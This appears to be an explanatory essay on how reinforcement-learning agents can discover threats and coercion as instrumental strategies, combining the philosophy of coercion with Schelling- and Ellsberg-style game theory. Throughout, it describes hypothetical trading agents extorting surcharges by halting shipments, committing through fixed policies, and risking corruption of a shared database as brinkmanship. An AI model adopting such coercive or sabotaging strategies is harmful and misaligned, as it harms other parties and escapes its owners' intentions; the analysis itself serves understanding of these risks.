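# When goal-directed learning agents discover threats and coercion as instrumental strategies

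## What a threat is and what it means for an agent to learn one

A threat is a commitment or announcement that one agent will harm another if the other does not do as it demands. Coercion is getting another agent to act by threatening or harming it, rather than by persuading, deceiving or paying it. Economists, philosophers and students of war built most of the theory of threats with people and states in mind, but it also fits software that learns by trial and error to raise a numerical score. Such software can learn to make threats without anyone programming it to, if harming another agent whenever that agent refuses something changes what the agent does.

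In a simple example, agent A ships components to agent B every day, and B builds something from them and sells it. On an ordinary day each earns 10. A can also ask B for a surcharge of 4, payable in advance, and A can stop the day's shipment, in which case neither earns anything from the trade. If A ships whatever B does, B has no reason to pay, since it earns 10 by refusing and 6 by paying. If A instead ships only on days when B pays, B chooses between 6 and 0, so it pays. A then earns 14 instead of 10 and, once B has settled into paying, never stops a shipment. Here A is the threatener and B is the target.

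### Threats and their neighbours

A promise is a pledge to benefit the other agent if it complies. Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, points out that an agent bears the burden of carrying out a threat only when the threat fails, whereas it has to deliver the promised benefit when a promise succeeds. A therefore has nothing to carry out on days when B gives in to its threat. If A had instead bought B's cooperation with a discount, it would pay on every day the discount worked.

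A warning tells the other agent about harm that the speaker does not control or would cause anyway. If A's factory has burned down and A tells B to expect no parts tomorrow, A has warned B.

Using brute force means taking something without needing the victim's cooperation. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted it with the power to hurt, which works best when held in reserve and only on a victim who can avoid the pain by giving in. If A could take 4 directly from B's account, that would be force. Some philosophers count force as a kind of coercion. Kiener, in *Coercion*, classes moving or confining a person's body as physical coercion. Learned threats are what Kiener calls volitional coercion, in which the coercer arranges the situation so that the victim has to choose the demanded act to avoid harm.

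A threat changes the target's options. Persuasion and deception change only the target's beliefs about those options, honestly in the first case and falsely in the second. Schiller, in *Is that a threat?*, likewise describes the aim of a threat as altering the conditions under which the other party decides. The categories can overlap, since a bluff is both a threat and a deception.

### The baseline

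"I will ship if and only if you pay" can describe a shakedown or an ordinary sale. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a back-alley robber and a pharmaceutical company could both propose "your money or your life", but only the robber would be making a threat. A proposal is usually considered a threat if the outcome the target likes less is worse than a baseline, which is what would have happened without the proposal. Otherwise it is an offer. People who keep their wallets do not normally get hurt, so the robber makes a threat. Someone who declines a package holiday is no worse off than before, so the travel agent makes an offer. A's demand is a threat if B has been getting parts at the ordinary price for months, but an offer if the two have never traded.

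"What would have happened" is ambiguous, though. The philosopher Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay set the terms of the modern debate, imagined an owner who beats a slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what usually happens (a statistical baseline) but a threat compared with what ought to happen (a moral baseline). Nozick used whichever of the two baselines the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat. Michael Gorr wanted to use the recipient's preferences in every case, but customers would prefer free electricity, so his view implies that a power company coerces anyone it threatens to cut off for not paying. Alan Wertheimer instead judged a proposal by whether the proposer would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, which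 often depends on the recipient's rights.

Moral baselines are hard to apply to two pieces of trading software whose entitlements nobody has settled. The statistical baseline is practical because an experimenter can read it from a log of how the two agents were doing before the refusal. However, it counts some offers as threats. The ethics course handout *Coercion* (2026) describes Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick that a merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a less attractive offer.

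Another useful test is whether the agent would still do the harmful thing if it could not affect the other's choice. A merchant whose costs have gone up would still stop selling at the old price. Agent A would keep shipping, because it loses 10 for each shipment it stops and can gain only B's payment by stopping. Pure hurting, as Schelling put it, "gains nothing and saves nothing directly", so unless it is done for sport or revenge, its purpose has to be influence.

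This extra question also misclassifies some cases. It misses the slave owner, whose beatings never depended on what the slave did. It counts as threats a fair amount of hard bargaining by sellers who would still profit at the old price. It can also miss harm done earlier, as in David Zimmerman's example of an employer who prevents anyone on an island from building boats and then offers the stranded people very low wages. A trading agent could likewise learn to drive off B's other suppliers first, after which its demands would look like offers.

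### Deterrence and compellence

Deterrence uses a threat to stop the target from doing something, while compellence, a term Schelling introduced in *The Art of Commitment*, uses a threat to make the target do something. For example, A is using deterrence if it threatens to stop shipments if B buys from a rival, and compellence if it stops shipments until B pays.

Deterrence and compellence differ mainly in who has to move first. The deterring side sets up its threat and waits. The compelling side usually has to begin the harm and continue it until the target gives way, so it must be able to withstand the strain for that long. It also has to set a deadline, or the target can put off complying indefinitely.

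Schelling's example is similar to the two traders. In June 1945 French forces had occupied part of northern Italy against Allied plans and announced that they would treat any attempt to dislodge them as a hostile act. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would receive no more American supplies until it withdrew from the Aosta Valley. The French depended completely on those supplies, and the message worked. Cutting off supplies does little damage on the first day and gives the other side no single moment at which to fight back.

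Both kinds of threat need an assurance that the harm will stop, or never start, if the target complies. In *Problems of Credible Strategic Conditionality in Deterrence*, Myerson (2018) expressed the deterrent value of a threat as proportional to the probability of punishment after a provocation minus the probability of punishment without one. In the trading example, let p be the chance that A stops the shipment after B refuses to pay, and q the chance that A stops it after B pays. B expects 10(1 − p) from refusing and 10(1 − q) − 4 from paying, so paying is better when p − q is above 0.4. If A stops 90% of shipments after refusals and 60% after payments, the difference is only 0.3, so B does better by refusing and A gets no surcharge, even though it does B a great deal of harm.

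### How a reinforcement learner comes by a threat

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something about its situation, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, fixed or learned, that it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed, and training adjusts the policy to increase total reward. Many tasks are divided into episodes, such as single plays of a game or simulated months of trading, with a fresh start after each. No teacher supplies the right action, so the agent has to explore by trying actions whose value it does not yet know, and balance this against using actions that have already done well.

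How far ahead the agent's training counts rewards is its horizon. A common way to set it is to maximise

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and γ (the discount factor) lies between 0 and 1. With γ near 0 only the next reward matters. Suppose that one stopped shipment is enough to make B pay on every later day. A gives up 10 today and gains an extra 4 a day from tomorrow, which is worth it when 4γ/(1 − γ) > 10, or γ above about 0.71. Training with γ = 0.5 would favour a policy that simply keeps shipping.

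In *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to specify what they want an agent to achieve, but not how. Because the method is left open, the agent can learn to use threats. A's reward is its profit, with no term for stopped shipments or B's compliance. Stopping shipments is instrumental, meaning that it becomes part of A's policy only because it raises profit. A "discovers" the threat in the sense that it tries the behaviour by chance during exploration and retains it through training.

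This is hard to learn. Early in training, A stops shipments more or less at random, which lowers its reward by 10 each time and puts no pressure on B, because p and q are equal. Stoppages have to become more frequent after refusals, and B's policy has to shift in response. A's learning rule then has to credit the extra 4s to stoppages that happened days earlier, even though A received its lowest rewards on those days. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and it arises whenever an action's benefit comes late. A learner can therefore fail to discover a threat that would have brought it high rewards.

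### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

Much of the research on conditional behaviour uses a barer setting than a supply contract. In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice. In the iterated version they play many rounds and remember what happened. The usual payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
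|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. But if both players defect, each gets 1, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. When the game repeats, a policy can depend on past moves. One such policy cooperates until the other player defects, then defects forever. Against it, steady cooperation earns 3 a round, while defecting earns 5 once and 1 in each later round. Cooperation is the better reply when 3/(1 − γ) > 5 + γ/(1 − γ), that is, when γ > 1/2. Here the players split the payoff equally, but other conditional policies keep the opponent cooperating while taking the larger share. Game theorists call this extortion.

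The baseline problem also arises in the prisoner's dilemma. A switch to permanent defection looks like a punishment when compared with the mutual cooperation before it, because it lowers the other player's payoff by 2 per round. But defection also gives a player the highest payoff when they cannot affect the other's choices, so the switch can equally be seen as the end of a favour. Agent A, by contrast, loses by stopping its shipments. Results from the prisoner's dilemma are therefore weaker evidence about threats that hurt the threatener to carry out.

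### When learned behaviour counts as a threat

Nozick gave six conditions for coercion, which can be simplified as follows: (1) the coercer aims to keep someone from an act; (2) the coercer communicates a claim to that person; (3) the claim describes a consequence that would make the act less desirable than refraining; (4) the person finds the claim credible; (5) the person refrains; and (6) they do so partly to make the consequence less likely. Several of these conditions concern states of mind, and it is unclear how to determine whether a small neural network trained on supply contracts has an aim.

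A workable test for threats in learned behaviour does not require the agent to intend or announce anything. The behaviour is a threat if it is conditional on the other agent's choice, leaves the other agent worse off than the baseline, and changes what the other agent does. Human threats often go unspoken too. Schelling noted that the Americans outside Mexico City in 1847 did not have to say what they could do to it. Actions may even be more convincing than messages. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) argued that talk cannot replace moves, because whoever makes a move visibly gives something up or takes a risk, which counts as evidence in a way that speech does not.

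To apply the test, an experimenter has to make the target refuse, because a target complies when a threat works and the log may then contain no harm. The experimenter can, for instance, replace B with a script that never pays and see whether A stops shipping. Replacing A with a version that always ships then shows whether B was paying because of the threat.

The test requires the target's behaviour to change, a condition that theorists of coercion have long disputed. Kiener reports that most theorists think coercion occurs only if the victim gives in, while others consider only the technique. For an agent to learn a threat, some target usually has to give in during training, or reward would not reinforce the behaviour. If the trained agent later threatens someone who refuses to comply, the threat has failed and the agent has not coerced anyone. The test is also morally neutral, so a power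 company's disconnection policy passes it, as does the unforgiving player in the prisoner's dilemma who enforces an equal split.

For a learning process to produce a threat, four things have to be in place:

- The threatener needs the power to harm. A has it only while B cannot easily buy the parts elsewhere.
- The target needs a believable link between refusal and harm. Credibility is the degree to which the target has reason to expect the threatener to go through with it, and B has some reason for doubt, since A loses 10 whenever it does.
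- The target has to respond. Schelling remarked that a driver who threatens a collision to get through an intersection will get nowhere against an unmanned vehicle. The same goes for a trading script with a fixed rule, though not for one that learns.
- The training signal has to reach back from the target's compliance to the threat. If A's episode ends on the day it stops a shipment, and B starts paying only in the next one, A's training records the loss of 10 and never connects the later payments with it.

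## When making a threat pays

The simplest threat to analyse has one demand and one reply. A threatener demands something that costs the target d to give up and is worth d to the threatener. If the target refuses, it risks harm h. Doing the harm costs the threatener c, and making the threat costs it k whatever the target does. The economist Daniel Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a lecture he first gave in 1959, analysed a game of this kind, in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener accepts or punishes. With d = 20, h = 100, c = 30 and k = 0, the outcomes are:

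| Outcome | Target | Threatener |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | −20 | +20 |
| Target refuses, threatener does the harm | −100 | −30 |
| Target refuses, threatener does nothing | 0 | 0 |

The table covers only the case where the threatener leaves a compliant target alone. If the threatener might not do so, the target has less reason to comply, as with the supplier that stopped shipments even after B had paid.

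### Two thresholds

Let p be the target's estimate of the probability that refusing will lead to harm. The target then loses p·h on average by refusing and d for certain by complying, so it does better to comply when p is above d/h, which is 0.2 here. For example, a target would comply if it estimated a one-in-four chance of harm but refuse if it estimated one in ten.

Ellsberg (1960) called this threshold the critical risk. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, he defined it for nuclear war as the probability of an American attack at which Soviet leaders would be indifferent between striking first and waiting. Striking first had a known outcome, like complying here, and waiting was a gamble, like refusing.

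The threatener has a different calculation. Suppose for now that something binds it to do the harm after any refusal, and let q be the chance that the target complies. (In the supply example q meant something else, the chance of a stoppage after payment.) The threat pays on average when

q·d > (1 − q)·c + k

or, rearranged, when q is above (c + k)/(c + d). With the numbers above that is 30/50, or 0.6. If 80% of targets comply, the threatener averages 16 from those that pay and loses 6 on those that refuse, for a net gain of 10. If half comply, it loses 5.

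A bound threatener is certain to do the harm, but the target may not know that, so p can be well below 1. The threatener doesn't know p either. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares coercers to poker players, who can see their own cards but not anyone else's. In practice, q is the threatener's guess at how many targets have a p above the critical risk.

If every target complies, c drops out and the threatener gains d − k. Schelling (1956) wrote in *An Essay on Bargaining* that "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". He concluded that a threat can be too large only if its size makes it hard to believe. Carrying out the threat also doesn't have to hurt the target more than the threatener. For example, a driver's threat to smash an old car with a new one may work if the other driver believes it.

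That conclusion holds only if the success rate is very close to 100%, though. Suppose c is 3,000 and 99% of targets comply. On average, the threatener collects 19.8 per threat from compliance but loses 30 from the 1% of targets who refuse. A threat that could be triggered by accident has the same problem.

### What changes the answer

The cost of making the threat, k, raises the compliance rate the threatener needs to break even. At k = 5, 70% of targets must comply, and at k = 20 or more the threatener can't gain even if every target complies. The cost of doing the harm, c, matters in proportion to how often targets refuse. With k = 0, the break-even compliance rate rises from one in three at c = 10 to 80% at c = 80.

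The size of the harm, h, affects how many targets comply, although it does not appear in the threatener's inequality. If h falls from 100 to 40, the critical risk rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If h is below d, even a target that is certain the threat will be carried out should refuse.

One of Schelling's examples shows how a threatener can get over that last obstacle. Two projects each cost 3 to carry out and are each worth 2 to one party and 4 to the other. The first party would never do either alone, so the second normally carries out both. Suppose the second party threatens to drop one project unless the first does it. The first party would lose 3 by complying and only 2 by refusing, so the threat fails even if the first party is certain it will be carried out. But if the second party threatens to drop both projects unless the first does one, the first party would lose 4 by refusing. The critical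 risk is now 3/4, so the threat can work if the first party thinks the chance of it being carried out is higher than that.

The size of the demand, d, pulls in two directions. A larger demand brings in more from each target that complies, but it also raises the critical risk, so fewer do. To see how these balance, suppose the targets' estimates of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then the share that comply is 1 − d/h, and with h = 100, c = 30 and k = 0 the results are:

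| Demand | Critical risk | Compliance needed to break even | Share that comply | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 75% | 90% | 6 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 60% | 80% | 10 |
| 35 | 0.35 | 46% | 65% | 12.25 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 38% | 50% | 10 |
| 70 | 0.70 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 90 | 0.90 | 25% | 10% | −18 |

The best demand in this case is (h − c)/2, or 35, and it yields a gain of (h − c)²/(4h). Doubling c to 60 cuts the best demand to 20 and the gain to 4. Once c reaches h, no demand yields a gain. These figures depend on the even spread, which is assumed for convenience. If targets believed threats less readily, the threatener would have to ask for less.

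Ellsberg, who had taken part in both decisions, later used critical risk to explain why American threats worked in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and failed against North Vietnam from 1964. Ellsberg (1970), in *"Coercive Diplomacy" in the Light of Vietnam*, wrote that the coercer has to raise the risk the target perceives, or lower the target's critical risk, until the perceived risk is the higher of the two. In Cuba the demand was easy to meet. The Soviet leaders could remove the missiles without endangering their regime, and refusing would not have saved the missiles, because an American attack would quickly have destroyed them. President Kennedy also let them know privately that American missiles in Turkey would go soon afterwards, which further reduced their net loss from complying. North Vietnam's critical risk looked much higher and its perceived risk much lower, and the United States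 could do little to change either. This explanation illustrates the model more than it tests it, because it was made after the fact, compares two very different crises and has no independent measure of either risk.

The model also assumes that the target loses exactly what the threatener gains, but the two amounts often differ. *The art of blackmail* (InvestSMART, 2013), a column by the economist Tim Harford, describes a woman who walked into a bank in December 1958, put down a glass of colourless liquid and passed the teller a note saying it was acid. The teller could have reasoned that the woman's best option, if refused, was to leave and try another bank. But the money wasn't the teller's, so the teller lost almost nothing by complying, and a tiny risk of acid was enough reason to do so. When police arrested the woman at a later robbery, her glass held tap water. Banks responded with locks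 and alarms that staff could not override.

A target can also raise its own d. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives the example of a target that publicly announces it will never give in, so that if it did, it would lose its credibility as well as whatever the threatener demands.

### When nothing binds the threatener

So far the threatener has had no choice about doing the harm. Now let it decide after the target has refused. Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction, which means starting from the last decision and working towards the first:

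1. The target has refused. The threatener can do the harm and lose 30, or do nothing and lose nothing. It does nothing.
2. The target can work this out in advance. Its p is 0, below the critical risk of 0.2, so it refuses.
3. The threatener can work that out too. A threat would gain it nothing and would cost it k, so if k is above 0 it makes no threat.

This result does not depend on the harm of 100. Even if the harm were a thousand times greater, the threatener would still prefer to do nothing after a refusal. Schelling considered it the distinctive feature of such threats that the threatener has no incentive to carry them out, either before the event or after it.

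A threat can be part of a Nash equilibrium even if it is non-credible, meaning that the threatener would drop it if the target refused. Suppose the threatener plans to harm anyone who refuses to pay, and the target plans to pay. The target does best to pay given that plan, and the threatener never has to carry out the harm. Neither can gain by changing its own plan alone, so the two plans form a Nash equilibrium. To rule out non-credible threats, game theorists often require a subgame perfect equilibrium, a stronger standard under which each player's plan is also its best choice at every point the game could reach, including points it never does reach.

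Rewards can lead a reinforcement learner to the same result without backward reasoning. Each time a target refuses and the learner does the harm, it earns 30 less than it would have by doing nothing, and training will weaken the behaviour unless some later reward makes up for the loss. If targets never refuse during training, the learner never incurs that loss, and a non-credible threat may remain in its policy.

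The backward-induction result also depends on what the threatener cares about. In the game studied in *Credible Threats* (2025), one player chooses whether to stay out or come in, and the other can respond to an entry by sharing or by paying to punish it. The second player gets angry if an entry comes as a surprise, and then prefers to punish. Suppose this player threatens to punish, the first player believes it, and the second believes that the first believes it. The second player now expects the first to stay out, so an entry would be a surprise and would cause enough anger to make punishment attractive, which means the threat becomes credible once it is believed. If an agent's reward is its profit, the reward has no term for anger, so punishing would still lower it.

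The same three steps do not rule out threats by an agent that will meet the target again, or whose response to a refusal affects something else it cares about. Doing nothing after a refusal then has a downside for the agent.

### When the harm pays for itself

Some threateners would gain by doing the harm. For example, a shop might profit from undercutting a rival that has cut its prices. Schelling described such a threat as no more than a communication of the threatener's incentives. The threat is easy to believe, but it is not ideal for extracting money, because the threatener also has a reason to do the harm after the target has paid.

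Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, analysed both costly and profitable harm. Their threatener cannot bind itself to act if the victim refuses, and cannot bind itself to hold back if the victim pays. Once it has done the harm, it cannot do it again. They reached three results:

- If the harm is costly to the threatener, it can extract nothing.
- If the harm is profitable and the game has a fixed last period, the victim pays nothing and the threatener does the harm.
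- If the harm is profitable and the game has no last period, the victim may make a stream of payments, and the prospect of further payments keeps the threatener from acting.

The lecture slides *Schelling on bargaining* contain a version that is easy to work through. In each period the target chooses a payment, and then the threatener decides whether to do the harm. If it does, the threatener gains b, the target loses h, and the game ends. Both discount the future by a factor of γ per period. Let h be 100 and γ be 0.9.

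In the first case, the threatener loses 30 by harming the target (b = −30). The target would pay only if it expected harm after some refusal. But harming the target ends the game, leaving the threatener with a loss of 30, while doing nothing leaves it with at least zero, because payments can't be negative. Doing nothing is therefore better however many periods are left, so the target never pays, and the threat fails as it does in the one-shot game.

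Now suppose the harm is worth 30 to the threatener and the game lasts ten periods. In the tenth period, the threatener gains 30 by doing the harm whether or not the target has just paid, so it does the harm. The target knows this and pays nothing. In the ninth period, the threatener therefore expects no further payments. Doing the harm now is worth 30, while waiting until the next period is worth 27 today, so it acts now, and the target again has no reason to pay. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, so the target pays nothing in the first period and suffers the harm then.

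This outcome is bad for both, because the target would rather pay 50 than lose 100, and the threatener would rather have 50 than 30. But paying would not protect the target, since the threatener could take the 50 and still gain another 30 by doing the harm, or use the same threat to demand more.

Without a last period, the target always has later payments it can withhold. The slides put the possible payments between (1 − γ)b and (1 − γ)h per period, or between 3 and 10. A perpetual payment of 3 is worth 30 today, which is what the harm is worth to the threatener, and a perpetual payment of 10 is worth 100, which is what the target would lose. The lower figure includes the payment due now. A threatener that has already received today's payment will compare 30 with the later payments alone, so those must be about 3.33 per period to keep it from carrying out the threat.

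The arrangement holds because, after a missed payment, both sides would expect no more payments, and the threatener would then do best to take its 30 immediately. But both sides could also have those expectations from the start, so paying nothing and suffering the harm at once is still an equilibrium of the endless game. The theory shows that a stream of payments is possible but does not predict that one will form.

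It also doesn't settle how much the target concedes. *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments* (Schwarz and Sonin, 2004) gives the example of a manager whose only sanction is to fire a worker. The worker has to put in just enough effort to make the manager indifferent between firing and keeping them, which is the least the manager would accept. A manager who could also impose small penalties could get more effort.

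Schwarz and Sonin note that medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with annual contributions. A single large payment works only in the unusual case where it removes the reason to attack. They cite a legend that the citizens of Rome gave Attila the Hun all their gold, which left him less to gain from conquering the city. Payments can also backfire by making the recipient stronger. In their model, risk-neutral parties can still find a stream of payments that keeps the peace, but risk-averse ones may not. This is because each concession shifts the balance of power and increases what the weaker side could lose later.

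Shavell and Spier assume that the harm can happen only once. A threatener who would gain from the harm therefore has a reason to wait, since acting ends the payments for good. If the threatener would lose by doing the harm, acting can't teach the target to meet later demands, because there won't be any. Schwarz and Sonin note that this second kind of threat also fails if the threatener can do the harm some fixed number of times. The last threat is then a one-time threat, which the target ignores, and the same reasoning rules out each earlier one.

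Publishing a secret or destroying the only copy of a file fits the assumption because A can do it only once. Stopping a day's shipment doesn't fit, because A can stop the next day's too. If the discount factor is high enough, B's later payments make up for what A loses by stopping one shipment. Shavell and Spier's first result therefore doesn't rule out profitable threats between agents that deal with each other every day.

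### Where threats are attractive

A low cost of inflicting harm does the most to make threats attractive. If c is 0, the break-even compliance rate is k/d. A program that sends a demand for 20 at a cost of 0.1 makes a profit if more than one target in 200 pays. A low c also brings the threatener closer to being willing to carry out the threat without any commitment, because it would lose little or nothing by doing so after a refusal.

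Depending on how its reward is defined, an agent can lose little or no reward by harming another, even when doing so costs it a lot of money. Suppose A's designers reward it for its profit minus B's, perhaps because they want it to beat a competitor. Stopping a shipment costs A and B 10 each, so A's reward doesn't change. If B pays A a surcharge of 4, A's reward rises by 8. The physical situation is the same, but c has dropped from 10 to 0.

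A target's vulnerability depends as much on its alternatives as on the threatener's power. B earns 10 a day from A's parts. If B could earn 7 with parts from another supplier, a stoppage would cost it only 3, and it would refuse a surcharge of 4 even if it were certain A would stop shipping.

Small demands suit a threatener that loses little by carrying out its threat. They lower the critical risk, so a target may comply even if it only slightly suspects that the threat is real, but they bring in little to offset the losses from refusals. With c = 30, a threatener that asks for 2 needs about 94% of targets to comply to break even. A demand may also be larger than it looks. If a target expects that paying 20 now will lead to four more demands for 20, giving in costs it 100 before discounting, as much as the harm would.

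Outside enforcement works against threats mainly by raising c, for instance through fines. Harford's column reports the judge Richard Posner's argument that blackmail victims have a counterthreat, because once the secret is out, a victim who has committed no crime has nothing to lose by going to the police. But courts can also help a threatener that is acting within the law. Schwarz and Sonin observe that a court can enforce the settlement of a legal dispute, so a plaintiff can take one payment and be bound to drop the case. A blackmailer can't make a binding promise to stop after one payment, and neither can a trading agent whose agreements nobody enforces.

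## How a costly threat becomes believable

If carrying out a threat would lower the threatener's payoff by 30, the target has good reason to expect the threatener to back down. Ellsberg listed four ways around this problem. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it loses by backing down, make the target unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational. He added that some threateners appear irrational because they are, and gave Hitler as an example. All four methods can work without making the harm certain. With a demand of 20 and a harm of 100, the threat works if the target puts the chance of harm above the critical risk of 0.2.

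### Binding and forfeits

A forfeit makes the threatener lose more by backing down than by carrying out the threat. Suppose the threatener deposits 35 with a third party, who keeps the money if the target refuses and the threatener doesn't punish it. After a refusal, the threatener loses 30 by carrying out the threat and 35 by doing nothing, so it carries out the threat. A target that knows about the deposit pays, and the threatener gets its 35 back. Schelling (1980) pointed out that commitments can usually be described as visibly and irreversibly lowering some of one's own payoffs. Binding oneself completely is like posting a forfeit so large that one would never choose to lose it.

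A commitment backed by a forfeit can fail if the person who would receive the forfeit can be paid to cancel it. In an example from Schelling, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000. The seller now seems to have no choice but to accept $16,000. But the seller could offer the third party a modest sum to cancel the bet, and the third party has reason to accept, since it will get nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Canceling is harder to arrange if the buyer bets with many people at once.

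Slantchev works through commitment in a crisis between two sides, each of which can escalate or back down. The payoffs, with the row player's first, are:

| | Other escalates | Other backs down |
|---|---|---|
| **Escalate** | −5, −5 | 1, −1 |
| **Back down** | −1, 1 | 0, 0 |

When neither side can commit, Slantchev's preferred prediction is that each escalates 20% of the time, for an average payoff of −0.2. If one side first removes its own option of backing down, as an army does by burning the bridge behind it, the other must choose between −5 for escalating and −1 for backing down. It backs down, and the committed side gets 1. This works only if the commitment is irreversible and observable. In the film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a device that will automatically contaminate the atmosphere after a nuclear attack, but it deters nobody because the Americans don't know about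 it.

A threatener has to commit to a conditional rule, under which it does harm only if the target refuses, and a trained policy is already a rule of this kind. Suppose agent A, the supplier from the earlier example, has learned to stop shipments when B refuses a surcharge, and its owner then deploys it with no further training. The argument that a threatener will back down assumes that it chooses again after the refusal, but a fixed policy need not. A's policy responds to the refusal by stopping shipments, even though this costs A 10. The commitment is weaker if the policy plans ahead while it runs, because it may then find that shipping is better.

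B still has to know what A will do. If it has A's source code, it may be able to read the rule there. The weights of a neural network are harder to interpret, but B could run a copy of A, refuse to pay it, and see whether it carries out the threat. It isn't obvious which side gains from this openness. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that visible code lets a threatener prove it will follow through, but also lets a target prove it will refuse, which leaves no reason to threaten it.

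Retraining weakens the commitment, because every stoppage that fails to produce a payment lowers A's reward. Suppose B expects that n days of refusals will train the stoppages out of A's policy. Refusing then gives B nothing for n days and 10 a day afterwards, which beats paying the surcharge and keeping 6 a day forever when

10γⁿ > 6

With a discount factor γ of 0.95, this holds for n up to nine. B should therefore hold out if a week of refusals would change A's policy, and pay if the policy will never change. But if B gives in before the week is over, its payments will reinforce the threat. A's owner can also step in and change the policy directly, so a fixed policy commits A only to the extent that the owner is willing to leave it in place while A loses money.

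### Giving the decision to an agent with other motives

A threatener can let someone who already has different incentives decide whether to carry out the threat, instead of changing its own incentives. Schelling's example is the use of thugs and sadists to collect extortion money. A debt collection agency also helps a creditor because debtors can't reach the creditor to plead.

One of his numerical games shows why paying for such an agent can be worthwhile. A player who moves second would like to punish the opponent for an unfavourable choice, but gets 0 by punishing and 1 by accepting. The opponent foresees this and makes the unfavourable choice, so the player gets 1. If the player irrevocably hands its move to an agent who earns more by punishing, the opponent makes the other choice, which is worth 5 to the player. The player keeps 3 after giving the agent 2.

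Deploying a trained agent is a form of delegation. An owner might find it too expensive to stop shipments, but the agent acts only on its reward function. If its designers left that expense out of the reward function, or rewarded the agent for making more profit than B, it will carry out threats that the owner would drop. The owner may not have planned this, and B may not believe it. Slantchev warns that a leader used to totalitarian government may refuse to believe that Congress constrains an American president, and the constraint then produces a deadlock instead of a concession. B might similarly assume that a human can always overrule the agent.

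### Doubt and irrationality

Ellsberg's other two techniques change the target's beliefs about the threatener's payoffs, not the payoffs themselves. A threatener can pretend that carrying out the threat would do it little harm. It can also pretend to believe this mistakenly, which Schelling thought more interesting because the target might then expect it to carry out the threat by mistake. Or it can pretend to want revenge, which is easier for a person who really is vengeful.

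The critical risk is often low, so a little doubt about whether the threatener would back down can be enough to make the threat work. If the target thinks there is a 25% chance that the threatener is the kind that always follows through, it should pay, even if it is sure every other kind would back down. Harford notes in his InvestSMART column that the bank robber with the glass of "acid" had already shown she was unusual.

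Pretending to be out of control fails as a tactic when the target doesn't believe it. Slantchev describes President Nixon telling Henry Kissinger that it would help if the Soviets and the North Vietnamese thought Nixon was out of control and might use nuclear weapons. The tactic did not get Nixon the peace agreement he wanted.

Learning agents often behave oddly in situations unlike their training, so B could reasonably fear that A will do something destructive. But, like deliberate stoppages, this erratic behaviour puts pressure on B to pay only to the extent that it is more common after refusals than after payments.

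### Brinkmanship

A threatener that can't credibly promise to cause a disaster may still be able to risk one. Schelling called this "the threat that leaves something to chance". The threatener takes a step that might lead to disaster, and it doesn't fully control whether the disaster happens. Schelling gave the example of limited war between nuclear powers, which neither side could be certain of keeping limited. The threatener has to make the situation more dangerous for both sides, not just announce a higher risk.

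Schwarz and Sonin modeled this idea. A victim can make continuous payments to an aggressor, and the aggressor can take an observable step that starts a war with some fixed probability. War is bad for both sides and ends the game. If the aggressor could only choose between peace and certain war, it would get nothing, as Shavell and Spier had found for costly threats. When it can also take the risky step, it can extract payments close to everything the victim would lose in a war.

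A version with separate periods shows how this works. Let the disaster cost the threatener 30 and the target 100, as before. The target is supposed to pay 5 per period, and both sides have a discount factor of 0.9. All payments from the next period onwards are then worth 45 today. If the target misses a payment, the threatener takes a step with a 20% chance of disaster, after which payments resume if both have been lucky. If the threatener ignores the missed payment, the target concludes that it can safely stop paying for good. After a missed payment, the threatener can therefore expect:

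- 0 if it does nothing
- −30 if it causes the disaster outright
- 0.8 × 45 − 0.2 × 30 = 30 if it takes the risky step

So the threatener takes the step. The target loses 50 in total if it pays on schedule, but would lose 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56 on average if it skipped one payment, so it pays. The disaster can happen only once, but the threatener can take the risk repeatedly, and it usually survives to collect the later payments that make the risk worthwhile. In this example, any step with less than a 60% chance of disaster would be worth taking.

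Schwarz and Sonin use the historical case of the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's preparations to invade Britain. D'Eon demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything would have made d'Eon a despised traitor in both countries, so the French court didn't take the demand seriously. D'Eon then published a pamphlet with small extracts and vague hints that more existed. Each hint might have led the English to look for the rest. France granted d'Eon an allowance and permission to stay.

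Small steps can also deter minor violations that a large threat would not. If the only punishment is a catastrophe, a target can commit a series of violations that are each too minor to justify it, which Slantchev calls salami tactics. Schelling proposed attaching a modest penalty to each violation. For example, a donor that would never cut off all aid might credibly threaten a small reduction after each misuse of funds.

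A deployed policy can supply the element of chance. Many reinforcement learning policies assign a probability to each available action and then choose one at random according to those probabilities. After each refusal, such a policy could have a 20% chance of corrupting a database that both agents need, and otherwise do nothing. No one would have to decide to destroy the database when the time came. If the owner can restore the database from a backup, however, most of the danger is gone and the threat is much weaker.

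The result depends heavily on what each side expects. The same game has an equilibrium in which the target never pays and the threatener never takes a risky step. Schwarz and Sonin also describe equilibria in which the threatener has to take a risky step every few years to remain credible, so war can break out even when both sides behave as expected. Ten steps, each with a 5% risk of war, would carry about a 40% chance of war overall.

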